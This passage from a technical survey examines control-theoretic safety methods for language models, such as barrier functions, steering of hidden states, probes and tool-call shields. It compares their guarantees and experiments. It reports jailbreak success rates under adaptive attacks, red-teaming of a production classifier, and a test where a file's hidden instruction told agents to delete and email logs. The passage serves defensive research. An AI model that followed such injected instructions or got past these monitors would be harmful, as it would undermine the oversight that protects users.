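to the hidden state. Suppose w · x = 1, so the estimate is 27%, and the limit is 10%. To meet the limit, w · x must rise to ln 9, or about 2.2. If w has length 2, this takes a push of length 0.6. The theorem states that no shorter push would do. A linear probe divides the hidden states along a flat boundary, and the shortest way to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it.

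Cheng and colleagues first set out to minimize the sum of the squared sizes of the pushes over all layers, accounting for how a push at one layer changes the hidden states at later ones. They found this intractable, so they solve the problem for each layer separately and ignore the effects on later layers. The pushes may then be larger than necessary, but every hidden state still ends up within the limit because each push can be as large as needed. The proof would work for any list of numbers that a program can change freely, so it doesn't depend on how language models work.

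The paper describes the result as guaranteed "in probability". With p = 10%, the theorem guarantees that the probe's estimate of the probability of toxicity will be at most 10%. This limits toxic texts to one in ten only if the probe's estimates match the true frequencies, including for hidden states that LiSeCo has just moved.

Cheng and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and used a separate classifier to judge whether the generated texts were toxic. The probe scores stayed below p on all three models, as the theorem requires, but the share of texts judged toxic was below p only on Mistral.

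| | Probe accuracy on held-out comments | Correlation between probe and separate classifier on generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 89.6% | 0.06 |
| Llama | 87.2% | 0.20 |
| Mistral | 86.0% | 0.38 |

The probes that did best on the comments agreed least with the separate classifier on generated text. Probe accuracy on the comments is therefore a poor guide to how well the guarantee limits toxicity in generated text. LiSeCo still reduced toxicity. With p = 1%, it did about as well on Llama as fine-tuning the model to follow instructions, and a lower limit led to fewer toxic texts. It increased the time per token by only 8% to 17%.

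According to a revised version of the paper, controlling the hidden states would amount to controlling the text if, for every possible hidden state, the probe's score equalled the score of the output that the remaining layers produce from it. The paper says this rarely holds in practice. It also tests how well the probes carry over to new material by steering English prompts towards Spanish. For prompts like those in training, the average probability that the text was Spanish was 99% with Llama and 91% with Gemma, a small Google model. For prompts of computer code, it fell to 89% with Llama and 29% with Gemma. LiSeCo therefore gives users a control that takes little compute and shifts the text in the intended direction, but they have to measure how much each setting changes the actual text.

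### Controlling only the first token

*Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada, 2025) keeps the dynamics that LiSeCo drops, but replaces the real model with an idealised one. It treats the network's depth as continuous time, so hidden states change smoothly from the first layer to the last instead of jumping between layers. Because models rescale their hidden states after each layer, each token's state moves on the surface of an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere).

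The controller can move the first token's state in any direction and at any speed. All other tokens follow the model's own rules, including attention, through which the first token influences them. Silvestre and colleagues compare this to a known technique that puts extra text before the prompt to keep the model from writing toxic text. Here the addition is a single token whose state changes with depth. Ordinary language models have no such token, so the method needs a modified architecture.

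Safety depends on the last token because its final state determines the next word. A classifier gives this state a toxicity score, and h is a chosen limit minus that score. The aim is to keep h at or above zero through all layers.

The control input affects h only indirectly. It sets the speed of the first token, and the first token's position affects the speed of the last token, which changes h. The control input therefore appears in the second derivative of h but not in the first. A car's brakes affect its distance from a wall in the same indirect way.

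The ordinary barrier condition is useless here, since it limits the rate of change of h, which the controller can't set directly. Silvestre and colleagues use a second-order barrier instead. They define

h₁ = rate of change of h + α(h)

and require that

rate of change of h₁ ≥ −α₁(h₁),

where α and α₁ are increasing functions that are zero at zero. The second line keeps h₁ from becoming negative. As long as h₁ is zero or more, h satisfies the ordinary barrier condition, so it can't become negative either. The text must start with both h and h₁ at zero or more.

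The main theorem states that h is such a barrier under two assumptions:

- The slope of the toxicity score is never zero in the relevant region, except in the interior of the safe set. Otherwise, small movements of the last token might not change the score.
- By moving the first token, the controller can influence the last token's speed in every direction.

Silvestre and colleagues prove that the second assumption holds at any given state for almost every choice of attention weights. They conclude that almost any smooth classifier with a suitable slope gives a barrier.

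That conclusion goes further than the proof. The weights for which control fails are extremely rare at each state, but they may differ from state to state. Similarly, almost every real number differs from 5, or from any other number we pick, yet no real number differs from all real numbers. Control of a given model could therefore fail at some states, even though failure at any particular state is very unlikely. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation via Barrier Lyapunov Control* and require anyone who relies on the result to check the actual weights over the whole region where the model will operate.

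Silvestre and colleagues offer an idea for a new architecture, but they leave the design of the controller to later work and report no experiments, so users don't yet have a working safeguard. The theorem covers only one pass through the layers, so the text has to meet the starting conditions again for every new token.

### Why unlimited control makes the proof easy

The car shows how much the theorem owes to unlimited control. Take the distance to the wall as h and let α(h) be half of h. Then

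h₁ = distance/2 − speed,

which is zero or more if the speed in metres per second is at most half the distance in metres. A car 60 m from the wall at 30 m/s just meets this condition. To keep h₁ from falling, the driver has to brake at 15 m/s². With brakes that strong, the car never reaches the wall. With the 5 m/s² of the earlier examples, it needs 90 m to stop and crashes. So the same function is a valid barrier for one car and not for the other.

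The barrier conditions in these papers all have the form

what happens anyway + influence × control input ≥ required amount.

If the control input can be arbitrarily large and its influence on h is not zero, there is always a solution. To prove that h is a barrier, one then only has to show that the influence is not zero, as Silvestre and colleagues state explicitly. If the input is limited, one would have to calculate which states the available control can still handle, which is the hard problem that reachability analysis was designed to solve.

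LiSeCo relies on the same freedom, since its pushes can be any size. Only the token filter lacks this freedom, because its controller has to choose tokens from the vocabulary. Its proof is therefore missing the part that unlimited control would provide.

Real models have practical limits that the equations leave out. The idealised controller can correct the first token at every instant, but the layers of GPT-2-small allow at most twelve corrections. The model may also write nonsense if the first token moves very differently from any token in training, and none of these theorems rules that out.

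### Adding a guaranteed distance

A barrier allows the system to come as close to the boundary as it likes. A text could remain just below the toxicity limit throughout, and a small error in the classifier or the controller would then be enough to push it over. Singh and colleagues keep the idealised model and the controllable first token, but require h to stay above a margin ε. They use a barrier Lyapunov function, a penalty that becomes infinite at the margin. One of their two versions is

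V(h) = ln( h / (h − ε) ).

The controller must bring this penalty down towards its value at a target distance h_c, which is larger than ε. Singh and colleagues can't require the penalty to fall to zero, because the toxicity score is never negative and so h can't exceed the toxicity limit.

In their simulation, ε is 0.1, h_c is 0.3, and the penalty must approach its target at a rate of 2. For h this means:

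- At h = 0.2, it must rise by at least 0.12 per unit of depth.
- At h = 0.3, it may not fall.
- At h = 0.4, it may fall by at most 0.28 per unit of depth.

The theorem then guarantees a clearance floor:

h at any later depth ≥ min{ h at the start, h_c }.

A text whose h starts at 0.25 never drops below 0.25, and one that starts at 0.45 may drop to 0.3 but no further. However, the starting state must already satisfy the required rate, so a text that starts at 0.2 is covered only if h is already rising fast enough before the filter has any effect. A program can check this before the model starts writing, but the paper offers nothing for prompts that fail.

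The calculation needs a smooth classifier. Many real classifiers are not smooth, so the filter may have to use a smooth approximation, and the margin can absorb some of the resulting error. If the approximation is never off by more than 0.04, a margin of 0.1 still leaves at least 0.06 according to the original classifier. The paper also proves that the same floor holds if something disturbs the control of the first token, provided that the designer knows the largest possible disturbance and tightens the condition to account for it.

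The guarantee lasts only while the hidden states remain in a region where the controller has influence, and nothing in the method keeps them there. The region can't include the least toxic state of all, because the slope of the toxicity score is zero at its minimum. Near such points the influence approaches zero, and the correction

(required amount − what the planned input already achieves) / |influence|

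can grow without bound. The filter may therefore demand enormous corrections even where the text is safest. Singh and colleagues assume that the input has no limit and claim no guarantee if it has one.

### A transformer with two tokens

Singh and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with two tokens and one attention head. Each token is a point on a circle, and toxicity depends on how far the second token points away from a chosen safe direction. The first row of the table gives the median of the smallest h in each of 150 runs. The rows on disturbances come from 40 runs per setting, in which an adversary interfered with the control input:

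| | Ordinary second-order barrier | Filter with margin |
|---|---|---|
| Median closest approach to the boundary | 0.080 | 0.340 |
| Runs that crossed the boundary | 0% | 0% |
| Runs that crossed it with a disturbance of 0.1 | 55% | 18% |
| Runs that crossed it with a disturbance of 0.2 | 78% | 65% |
| Control effort (root mean square) | 0.43 | 24.2 |

The new filter kept a much larger distance but used 56 times as much control effort. At a speed of 24.2, the first token would go around a circle of radius 1 almost four times per unit of depth. Unlimited control can allow motion this fast, and it's hard to see how a network with separate layers could reproduce it.

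Even without a disturbance, 1.3% of the runs came closer to the boundary than the margin allows, although the theorem rules this out. The theorem assumes that the controller adjusts its input continuously, whereas the simulation updates it in small steps. Singh and colleagues consider this difference a plausible cause but haven't tested it with smaller steps. With a disturbance of 0.1, the share rose to 42%. The runs with the disturbance used the filter without the tightened condition, so they don't contradict the theorem on disturbances.

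The guarantees in Singh and colleagues' paper concern the idealised model and the classifier's score, "not about the behaviour of a deployed LLM". The idealised model leaves out separate layers, rounding errors, the causal mask that stops tokens from attending to later ones, and the random choice of the next token. Singh and colleagues make no claim about practical safety and leave it to future work to fit even GPT-2 into their equations.

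## Does the control machinery add anything to a good classifier?

The guarantees for text in the previous sections hold only as far as a learned classifier is right about what counts as harmful. A developer could use the classifier alone, stopping the model whenever the classifier signals danger, without any dynamics, value function or barrier condition. To measure what control theory adds, an experiment has to keep the classifier or the training data the same and change only the control machinery. The papers on ReGuard, BRT-Align and BarrierSteer contain such comparisons, although something else usually changes too.

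### Learning from consequences or from opinions

In the driving test, Pandya and colleagues compared ReGuard with two steering policies that started from the same small language model. Both learned from a reward for each individual answer, without a simulator carrying out the action. For one policy, a language model judged whether the chosen turn would keep the car safe and let it reach the goal. For the other, the judge only checked whether the turn matched the one chosen by the filter that sees the car's true state.

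| What the policy learned from | Reached the goal safely | Failed | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated consequences (ReGuard) | 77.3% | 18.8% | 66 hours |
| A language model's opinion of each turn | 44.4% | 55.6% | 16 hours |
| Agreement with the true-state filter | 81.9% | 16.2% | 16 hours, plus 1 for the filter |

Pandya and colleagues attribute the gap between 77.3% and 44.4% to training on long-run outcomes. But the judge in the second row was also asked about the future, so that policy learned from a forecast too, though a poor one. Language models did badly at such forecasts in this environment. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, approved 95% of actions both when its own steering then kept the car safe and when it didn't. The two policies were also trained with different algorithms, and ReGuard trained four times as long.

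The two policies trained on single answers are a cleaner comparison because they share the model, the algorithm and the training time. Only the reward differs, and it accounts for a gap of 37.5 percentage points. The true-state filter already accounted for which turns the car could survive, so its labels reflected long-run consequences and the language model only had to copy them. Looking ahead clearly matters here, but it can happen before the language model's training begins. For a car with three state variables, solving the control problem and copying the solution took 17 hours and produced a better driver than ReGuard. This approach works only where someone can solve the control problem using the true state.

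The copied policy drove well when it steered the whole way, but it hardly helped as a fallback. Pandya and colleagues paired it with a monitor trained on 200,000 examples to predict whether the next step would end in failure. The car moves 5 m between decisions and needs 12 m to turn away from the edge of the road. Suppose it is heading straight for the edge from 16 m away. An exact safety filter would intervene immediately, because at the next decision the car will be 11 m away, too close to turn in time. The one-step monitor raises no alarm at 16, 11 or 6 m. It raises one only at 1 m, when even a perfect fallback could not keep the car on the road.

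Pandya and colleagues credit ReGuard's better results to training the monitor and the fallback together, but their experiment shows only that the monitor has to warn early enough. They didn't test the copied policy with ReGuard's monitor, or ReGuard's fallback with the monitor that warns late. They also didn't train a separate classifier on the true-state filter's labels for which positions the car can still recover from. Such a classifier might work just as well, in which case control theory would have contributed only the labels.

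### The worst moment or the last one

BRT-Align has two versions that use the same data, network design and failure classifier. The recursive version learns to predict the lowest margin still to come, and the other learns to predict the margin of the finished text. Because both look ahead from the current hidden state, comparing them tests the recursion from control theory but not the value of looking ahead. To test that, Karnik and Bansal would have needed a third version that rates only the text so far.

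The table gives the share of offensive answers that steering made inoffensive, and the average position of the first flagged token:

| Model | Made inoffensive: recursive | Made inoffensive: final label | Same steering settings? | First flag: recursive | First flag: final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 84.8% | 84.7% | Yes | 7.8 | 13.5 |
| Llama2-7b | 73.1% | 70.6% | Yes | 10.2 | 13.4 |
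| Ministral-8B | 69.4% | 66.5% | No (radius) | 11.8 | 14.4 |
| Falcon-7B | 54.0% | 28.6% | No (threshold) | 7.4 | 10.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.4% | 61.0% | Yes | 12.3 | 28.9 |

On Qwen2-1.5B, the recursion makes no difference to steering. On Llama2-7b and Ministral-8B, its advantage is smaller than the variation between training runs. The 6-point gain on gpt-oss-20b exceeds that variation, so it may well be real.

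The gap is striking for Falcon-7B, but there the recursive version starts steering at a value of 0.1 and the final-label version only at 0. A higher threshold means more interventions. However, Karnik and Bansal searched the same thresholds for both versions and kept whichever gave the best sum of safety, coherence and diversity. If 0.1 had made the final-label version much safer with little loss of coherence or diversity, they would have chosen it, so the threshold is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

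Extra training is another possible explanation. The recursive version starts from the finished weights of the final-label version and trains for another 10 to 30 passes through the data. A fair test would give the final-label version the same number of extra passes.

The advantage also nearly disappears when the test includes prompts that didn't lead to offensive answers. In a single run on all prompts, 97.0% of Falcon-7B's answers were inoffensive with the recursive version and 96.7% with the final-label version. The final-label version was slightly ahead on Llama2-7b (96.2% against 95.9%) and Ministral-8B (97.1% against 96.6%).

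The recursion more clearly affects the timing of warnings, which come about 3 to 6 tokens earlier on four models and 17 tokens earlier on gpt-oss-20b. It also causes more false alarms. On Llama2-7b, the recursive version flagged 25% of the inoffensive answers and missed 1.5% of the offensive ones, compared with 16% and 4% for the final-label version. This test favours the final-label version, which learned to predict the exact margin the test uses as its label.

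Any monitor that raises the alarm more readily will tend to raise it sooner. Lowering the alarm threshold of the final-label version might make it raise the alarm the same few tokens earlier, with the same number of false alarms. Testing this would require setting both versions to the same false-alarm rate before timing them, and Karnik and Bansal report no such comparison.

### One detector, three corrections

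Because BarrierSteer's barriers are ordinary classifiers, anything control theory adds has to come from the correction. Tran and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-9B by keeping the learned barriers as the detector and trying two simpler changes to the hidden state in place of the barrier update. One adds a fixed vector, the difference between the average safe and the average unsafe hidden state. The other removes the part of the hidden state that lies along this vector. Without any defence, the nine known attacks succeeded 19.50% of the time.

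| Correction | Applied at every token | Applied only when the detector fires |
|---|---|---|
| Add the fixed vector | 19.00% | 18.17% |
| Remove the component along it | 13.61% | 12.50% |
| Barrier update | not tested | 0.00% |

With the same detector, the form of the correction makes a large difference. But the fixed corrections were weak baselines, since they did little even when they were always on. Tran and colleagues tested the added vector at only one strength but the barrier update at seven. Neither fixed correction uses the slope of the classifier at the current hidden state. Testing a plain step along that slope, with no barrier condition, would show whether control theory matters or whether any correction guided by the classifier would work as well.

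The order also changes when the attacker adapts to the defence. Adaptive Attack succeeded 32% of the time when the component was removed at every token and 53% of the time with the barrier update. But removing the component at every token also lowered the model's score on the GSM8K mathematics test from 74% to 50% and raised its refusals of harmless prompts from 28% to 43%. With the barrier update, the score stayed at 74% and refusals rose only to 32%. Tran and colleagues didn't run Adaptive Attack against the versions that wait for the detector.

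An even simpler response to an alarm is to stop generating. BarrierSteer changes nothing until its detector fires, so under greedy decoding the steered and unsteered answers are identical up to that point. If steering made a harmful answer harmless, the detector must have fired during the original answer, and stopping there would have prevented the rest of it. Steering reduced the success rate of the known attacks to zero on Gemma-2-9B, so stopping at the first alarm should have done the same.

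Steering could still be better than blocking because the user gets an answer. This advantage is largest when the detector raises a false alarm, since blocking would cut off a harmless reply that steering might leave usable. Assessing it would require knowing how often the detector fires on harmless prompts and how good the steered answers are in those cases. The reported refusal and exam scores cover all prompts together, so they don't separate the detector's mistakes from the effect of the correction.

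A record of the alarms would also help explain the 53% under Adaptive Attack. If the detector fired during most of the successful attacks, the correction failed where a blocker would have stopped them. If the detector didn't fire, a better correction wouldn't help.

### Curved and flat boundaries

Tran and colleagues also replaced their neural barriers with linear ones, but on Qwen2-1.5B rather than Gemma-2-9B. They used the 14 categories of harm from the merging experiment and trained both kinds of barrier on the same data. The undefended model gave harmful answers to 22.8% of the prompts.

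| How the 14 barriers were combined | Neural barriers | Linear barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Only the two most violated | 10.60% | 12.44% |
| All as separate constraints | 1.82% | 8.87% |
| Merged into one smooth barrier | 0.86% | 2.89% |

The neural barriers did better than the linear ones in every row, so the extra flexibility seems to help. How the barriers were combined mattered at least as much, because merged linear barriers left far fewer harmful answers than neural barriers combined using only the two worst violations. A linear barrier for this model has about 1,500 parameters and a neural one has 5.9 million, so the neural barriers' advantage may come from their size as well as the shape of their boundary.

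All of these runs used a steering strength of 1, at which Qwen2-1.5B refused three quarters of harmless prompts in the main experiment. Without refusal rates for this test, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from a more accurate boundary and how much from the model refusing more prompts.

Results for SaP, which represents the safe states as a polytope, also suggest that the classifier limits what steering can achieve. Tran and colleagues increased SaP's penalty for unsafe states twentyfold on Gemma-2-9B, but the attack success rate stayed between 8.0% and 8.5%. They attribute this to SaP's boundary and its step-by-step optimisation rather than to weak steering.

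### Detecting and blocking in production

Tran and colleagues cite work at Anthropic to argue that classifiers on hidden states are good enough for real use. That work, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), describes a system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system has no model of the dynamics and never corrects a hidden state.

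Its first stage is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the hidden states from all layers at every token. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, as in BarrierSteer, but the probe doesn't have to rate every token of a harmful exchange as harmful. Training first averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token can't cause an alarm. It then weights the error at each token in proportion to

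e^(average score at that token).

Suppose the average scores at three points in a harmful exchange are −3, −2 and 4, where positive numbers indicate harm. The last point gets 99.7% of the weight, so the probe gets almost no penalty for rating the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same rule heavily penalizes even one confident alarm, which is appropriate because one alarm blocks the rest of the answer.

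BRT-Align's recursion lowers the value of a harmless opening if harm follows, whereas Anthropic's training leaves such an opening unflagged until there is evidence of harm. Many harmless conversations begin the same way, so an early alarm would block them too. Waiting for evidence adds little risk when a program can stop the text at any token, provided the alarm comes before the user has read enough to cause harm.

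If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange, and the system combines both scores. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which normally means scoring requests without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the system marked 0.05% of queries for refusal. The system needed about a fortieth of the compute of an earlier design that ran a Haiku-sized classifier on every exchange.

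People paid to break the system made about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours of work. They found one high-risk vulnerability, an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. No attack worked on all eight. Skilled attackers outside this programme did find such attacks on the preceding version, which had two stages but no probe.

These results are strong evidence for detection and blocking, but weaker evidence for using hidden states alone, because the deployed system also relies on a second language model. Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe by itself on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, nearly as few as with the Haiku classifier. But they counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point in the answer, even after most of the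 harmful text, and they acknowledge that the test may understate the danger.

Anthropic's numbers can't be compared directly with BarrierSteer's because Anthropic's system covers one narrow group of topics, protects a much larger model, and faced human attackers instead of a fixed list of attack programs. But one finding is relevant to designing a fair test. The probe got worse as it read fewer layers, and BRT-Align and BarrierSteer each read only layer 20, so a steering method that beats a single-layer detector may not have beaten a good classifier.

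### What a fair comparison would need

Most of these tests don't give the methods equal compute. ReGuard and the recursive version of BRT-Align both had more training than the methods they were compared with. Tran and colleagues made BarrierSteer's networks about the same size as SaP's (23.6 and 25.7 million parameters on Qwen2-1.5B), but there is no such match for the linear barriers or the fixed vectors.

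BRT-Align and BarrierSteer also need judges other than the classifiers that labelled their training data. ReGuard avoids this problem in the driving test because a simulator registers the collisions.

Only Tran and colleagues tested several methods against an attack program that adapts to each defence, and on Gemma-2-9B this changed how the methods ranked. Karnik and Bansal leave adaptive attackers to future work, and ReGuard's driving and shopping tests had no attacker.

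The steering experiments used small language models, ranging from 1.5 billion parameters to 20 billion (gpt-oss-20b). Tran and colleagues say that BarrierSteer is not yet ready for production and that a proper test requires access to a frontier model's hidden states.

The most informative experiment would run one strong detector at a fixed false-alarm rate on such a model and vary only the response to an alarm: stopping, a plain step along the classifier's gradient, or the barrier update. Separate attackers would adapt to each version, and independent judges would rate the answers for harm and usefulness. Anthropic already has the detector and the hidden states, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest using the classifier's signals to guide token selection as future work.

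## Which of control theory's guarantees survive the transfer?

Safety filters rely on the argument that every allowed action leaves the fallback available. This argument is as valid for texts and shopping carts as it is for cars, but it guarantees safety only if its premises are true. Those premises concern the dynamics, the state, the failure set, the opponent, the controller's authority and the value function.

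### Six premises

Anyone with a model's weights can compute its dynamics exactly, but most methods use a simpler version. BarrierSteer assumes that the controller can add any vector to the previous hidden state, and the proofs for idealised transformers treat the layers as continuous time. Miyaoka and Inoue's token filter doesn't need a simplified version, because appending a given token to a text has only one possible result.

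*Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) explains when a continuous-time equation is a fair description of a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. Under mild conditions, a network with enough layers and small enough corrections follows the equation as closely as one likes. So some network is close to the equation, but a particular model with 12 layers may be far from it.

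For certain kinds of weights, the equations also predict that the hidden states of all tokens converge as depth grows. If tokens cannot attend to later ones, the first token determines what they converge to. The survey describes a test in which researchers ran a sentence through GPT-2 XL and kept feeding the last layer's output back into the first layer. After four passes, the output was almost entirely the word "The" repeated. This supports the idea of controlling a model through its first token. But after a single pass, which is how people use the model, the tokens still decoded to many different words.

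The full text is a sufficient state for text generation, but most methods use a learned summary of the past. For open-ended text, a classifier always defines the failure set, whereas ReGuard gets exact margins from its simulator.

A user is the hardest opponent to bound, because nothing limits what a person may type. Hu and colleagues use recorded attacks in place of the worst case. Singh and colleagues bound a disturbance to the controller's own input, which doesn't cover what users type. Most other methods model no opponent.

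Methods that block or stop the model's output have real control authority. Methods that push hidden states only assume that a push will change the text as intended, and the token filter assumes that at least one token will always pass. The value function is usually a neural network with no proven limit on its errors.

In the table below, "meets" means the premise holds by construction in the method's own setting, "weakens" means a learned or statistical substitute replaces it, and "drops" means the method omits it or assumes it without a check. The last row covers the shield for tool-using agents from *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*.

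| Method | Dynamics | State | Failure set | Opponent | Authority | Value function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent filter for robots | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Drops | Meets | Weakens |
| Dialogue barrier | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Meets | Weakens |
| ReGuard | Meets | Weakens | Meets | Drops | Meets | Weakens |
| BRT-Align | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Drops | Drops | Weakens |
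| BarrierSteer, LiSeCo | Drops | Weakens | Weakens | Drops | Drops | Weakens |
| Token filter | Meets | Meets | Weakens | Meets | Drops | Weakens |
| Idealised transformer with margin | Drops | Meets | Weakens | Weakens | Drops | Meets |
| Shield for tool calls | Weakens | Weakens | Meets | Meets | Meets | Meets |

Some of these entries overstate the guarantees. ReGuard takes its dynamics and failure set from its simulator, and the only disturbance the token filter accounts for is the random sampling of tokens. The barrier function for the idealised transformer is proven, but nobody runs that model. The shield does best because it protects a file system, where a program can check what happened.

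### Trusting the machine instead of the model

In control engineering, the plant is the machine that a controller acts on. Engineers who know enough about the plant can check every command before it takes effect, without needing to understand where the command came from.

*Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to robots that follow a language model's commands. The model proposes a short sequence of movements. For each step, a safety layer computes a region containing every position the robot could be in, then checks whether any region touches an obstacle. If one does, a program adjusts the movements. If it finds no safe adjustment in time, the robot falls back on its previous safe plan. The safety layer computes these regions forwards from the present state, whereas the safety value function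 works backwards from failure.

The safety layer relies on recorded runs rather than equations for the robot's motion. Because the robot may behave differently between the recorded points, the layer enlarges each region by L · δ/2 in every direction. L is the maximum rate at which the outcome can change as the state or command changes, and δ is the greatest distance from any possible situation to the nearest recorded one. If L is 2 and δ is 10 cm, the region grows by 10 cm on each side. The layer adds further allowances for noise and for the curvature of the motion. Overly large regions make the robot stop needlessly, but they don't cause collisions.

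The guarantee assumes that noise stays within known bounds, obstacles don't move, and the robot senses all of them at once and can brake to a stop in a known number of steps. Hafez and colleagues estimate L from the recorded runs, so too low an estimate would make the regions too small. The program also checks a plan only when an obstacle is within a set distance, so that distance must exceed the braking distance.

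None of these assumptions concerns the language model, so the robot won't hit a wall even if the model misinterprets an instruction or follows one from an attacker. But the guarantee covers only collisions, so the robot could still deliver the wrong medicine.

Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, analyse the controller as well. They consider a company that submits a finished neural-network controller to a regulator. They combine the controller and plant into one function that gives the next state, and look for a box of states that this function maps into itself. For example, if every speed between 20 and 30 m/s leads to a speed between 20 and 30 m/s at the next control step, a speed that starts in that range stays in it at every later step. Such a box is forward invariant, and the system is safe if the box contains no unsafe states.

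An existing verification program can prove this for every state in the box, although it may run out of time and return "unknown". Because invariant sets are rarely box-shaped, Song and colleagues train an invertible network that distorts the state space until a box fits. Every latent state corresponds to exactly one original state, so no information is lost, unlike in the robot filters' encoders. The method found proven invariant sets for all 45 test systems, while the baseline found none.

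This proof holds for one controller with fixed weights, so every update needs a new proof. It also applies only to networks that turn a plant's state into a command, so it doesn't cover language models. Applying it to text generation would mean verifying a state of up to 19 million numbers even for GPT-2-small.

### A plant made of tools

For software agents, the counterpart of a robot's physics is how tools respond to calls. In their paper on the shield, Baheri and Wei describe the agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it has write access and whether it has obtained confirmation. From logs, they count how often each call led from one combination of facts to another, then add an allowance for sampling error. If each of 100 calls has two possible outcomes and appears 4,000 times, an allowance of about 3 percentage points covers all 100 at once with 95% confidence. A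 call that misfired 12% of the time in the logs is then treated as misfiring up to 15% of the time.

The risk then follows from a calculation that works backwards from the end of the task:

risk with k calls left = max over permitted calls of max over plausible probabilities of E[risk with k − 1 calls left]

Any agent behind the shield has the same upper limit on its probability of causing a listed harm during the task, so a company can replace the language model without recalculating anything. A program finds a useful shield by forbidding calls one at a time until the risk is low enough, starting with those it can forbid for the largest drop in risk and the least loss of the agent's freedom.

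Baheri and Wei's shield assumes that any call the logs don't cover could lead to the worst of its possible outcomes. In the file-system test, the logs contained no examples of the dangerous sequences. A shield without this assumption treated those sequences as impossible, certified a risk of zero, and let an adversarial agent do harm every time. Baheri and Wei's shield stopped the agent while forbidding only 4.2% of the combinations of situation and call.

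Seven controllers also ran behind the shield, six of them based on small Qwen2.5 models. In 30% of runs on average, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. The controllers caused harm in 0% to 84.7% of runs without the shield and in none of the 1,050 runs with it. The shield raised the success rate of one 3-billion-parameter model from 3.3% to 38.7%, because after a refusal the model went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

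The weak point is that the list of facts may be incomplete. If something in the agent's history that isn't on the list can shift the outcome probabilities by one percentage point, the limit for a ten-call task may rise by ten percentage points, twice the 5% risk that Baheri and Wei allowed. Their statistical test detected the omission when they removed the fact about confirmation, but they stress that such a test can never certify that a list is complete.

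### Counting harmful answers

A short list of facts cannot describe an open-ended conversation. One alternative is to treat the language model as a black box, run it many times and count the harmful answers.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, do this for a single prompt, using the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard method from 1934. Suppose a model gives 100 independent answers to a prompt and none is harmful. If the true probability of harm were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^100. The upper end of a 95% interval is the p at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

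1 − 0.025^(1/100) ≈ 3.6%

The interval starts at zero if none of the 100 answers is harmful, and runs from 0.025% to 5.4% if one is. Lowering the upper end to 0.1% takes about 3,700 answers, none of them harmful, which is also the number GenCtrl's formula gives for two bins.

The paper's contribution is a deterministic lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer. A program can compute the exact probability of any text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If three tokens with probabilities of 1%, 30% and 50% already make an answer harmful, the model gives a harmful answer at least 0.15% of the time. The bound assumes that a harmful text stays harmful whatever follows. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful openings found gives a valid lower bound, even if the search misses most of them. To search efficiently, the program prioritises probable texts whose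 hidden states resemble those of known harmful answers.

In one experiment, Llama-3.2-3B received a request for the ingredients of an explosive. With 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answer and gave an upper bound of 5.2% on the probability of one. The search proved that the probability was at least 0.00004%. The upper bound is more than 100,000 times the lower bound, mainly because 1,000 tokens were enough for only about 70 sampled answers.

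The search improves the lower bound, which can prove a model unsafe. Calling a model safe requires an upper bound, and the paper provides only the standard interval for that.

Both bounds apply to one prompt, one model with fixed settings and one definition of harm. In three of the four experiments, an answer counted as harmful if it contained one of three listed terms. For a question about hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi, one of the terms was Scapy, an ordinary networking package, so an answer that mentioned it while warning that hacking is illegal counted as harmful. Nazeri and colleagues plan to extend the method to distributions of prompts, but that still wouldn't cover an attacker who searches for the worst prompt.

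### Twenty turns at 99%

A bound for one turn gets much weaker over a conversation. If each turn is safe with a probability of at least 0.99, then 20 turns in a row are safe with a probability of at least

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82.

At 0.95 per turn, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 turns is only 0.36. Multiplying the probabilities is valid even if the user adapts to earlier replies, provided that the per-turn probability is the worst case over all safe conversations and permitted messages. But the result is often pessimistic, because a real conversation is seldom at its most dangerous on every turn.

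Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, tighten the bound by grouping similar conversations into modes. Suppose a turn within a mode stays safe, and in the mode, with a probability of at least 0.998, and only turns that change the mode are as risky as 0.99. For 20 turns with three changes, the bound is

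0.998^17 × 0.99^3 ≈ 0.94.

The gain depends on the limit of three mode changes. A user who changes the mode at every turn brings the bound back to 0.82, so a certificate against such users needs a reason why they can't exceed the limit. Liu and colleagues also prove that improving on the simple product requires some additional structure, because the product is exact when every turn is an independent draw with the same chance of failure.

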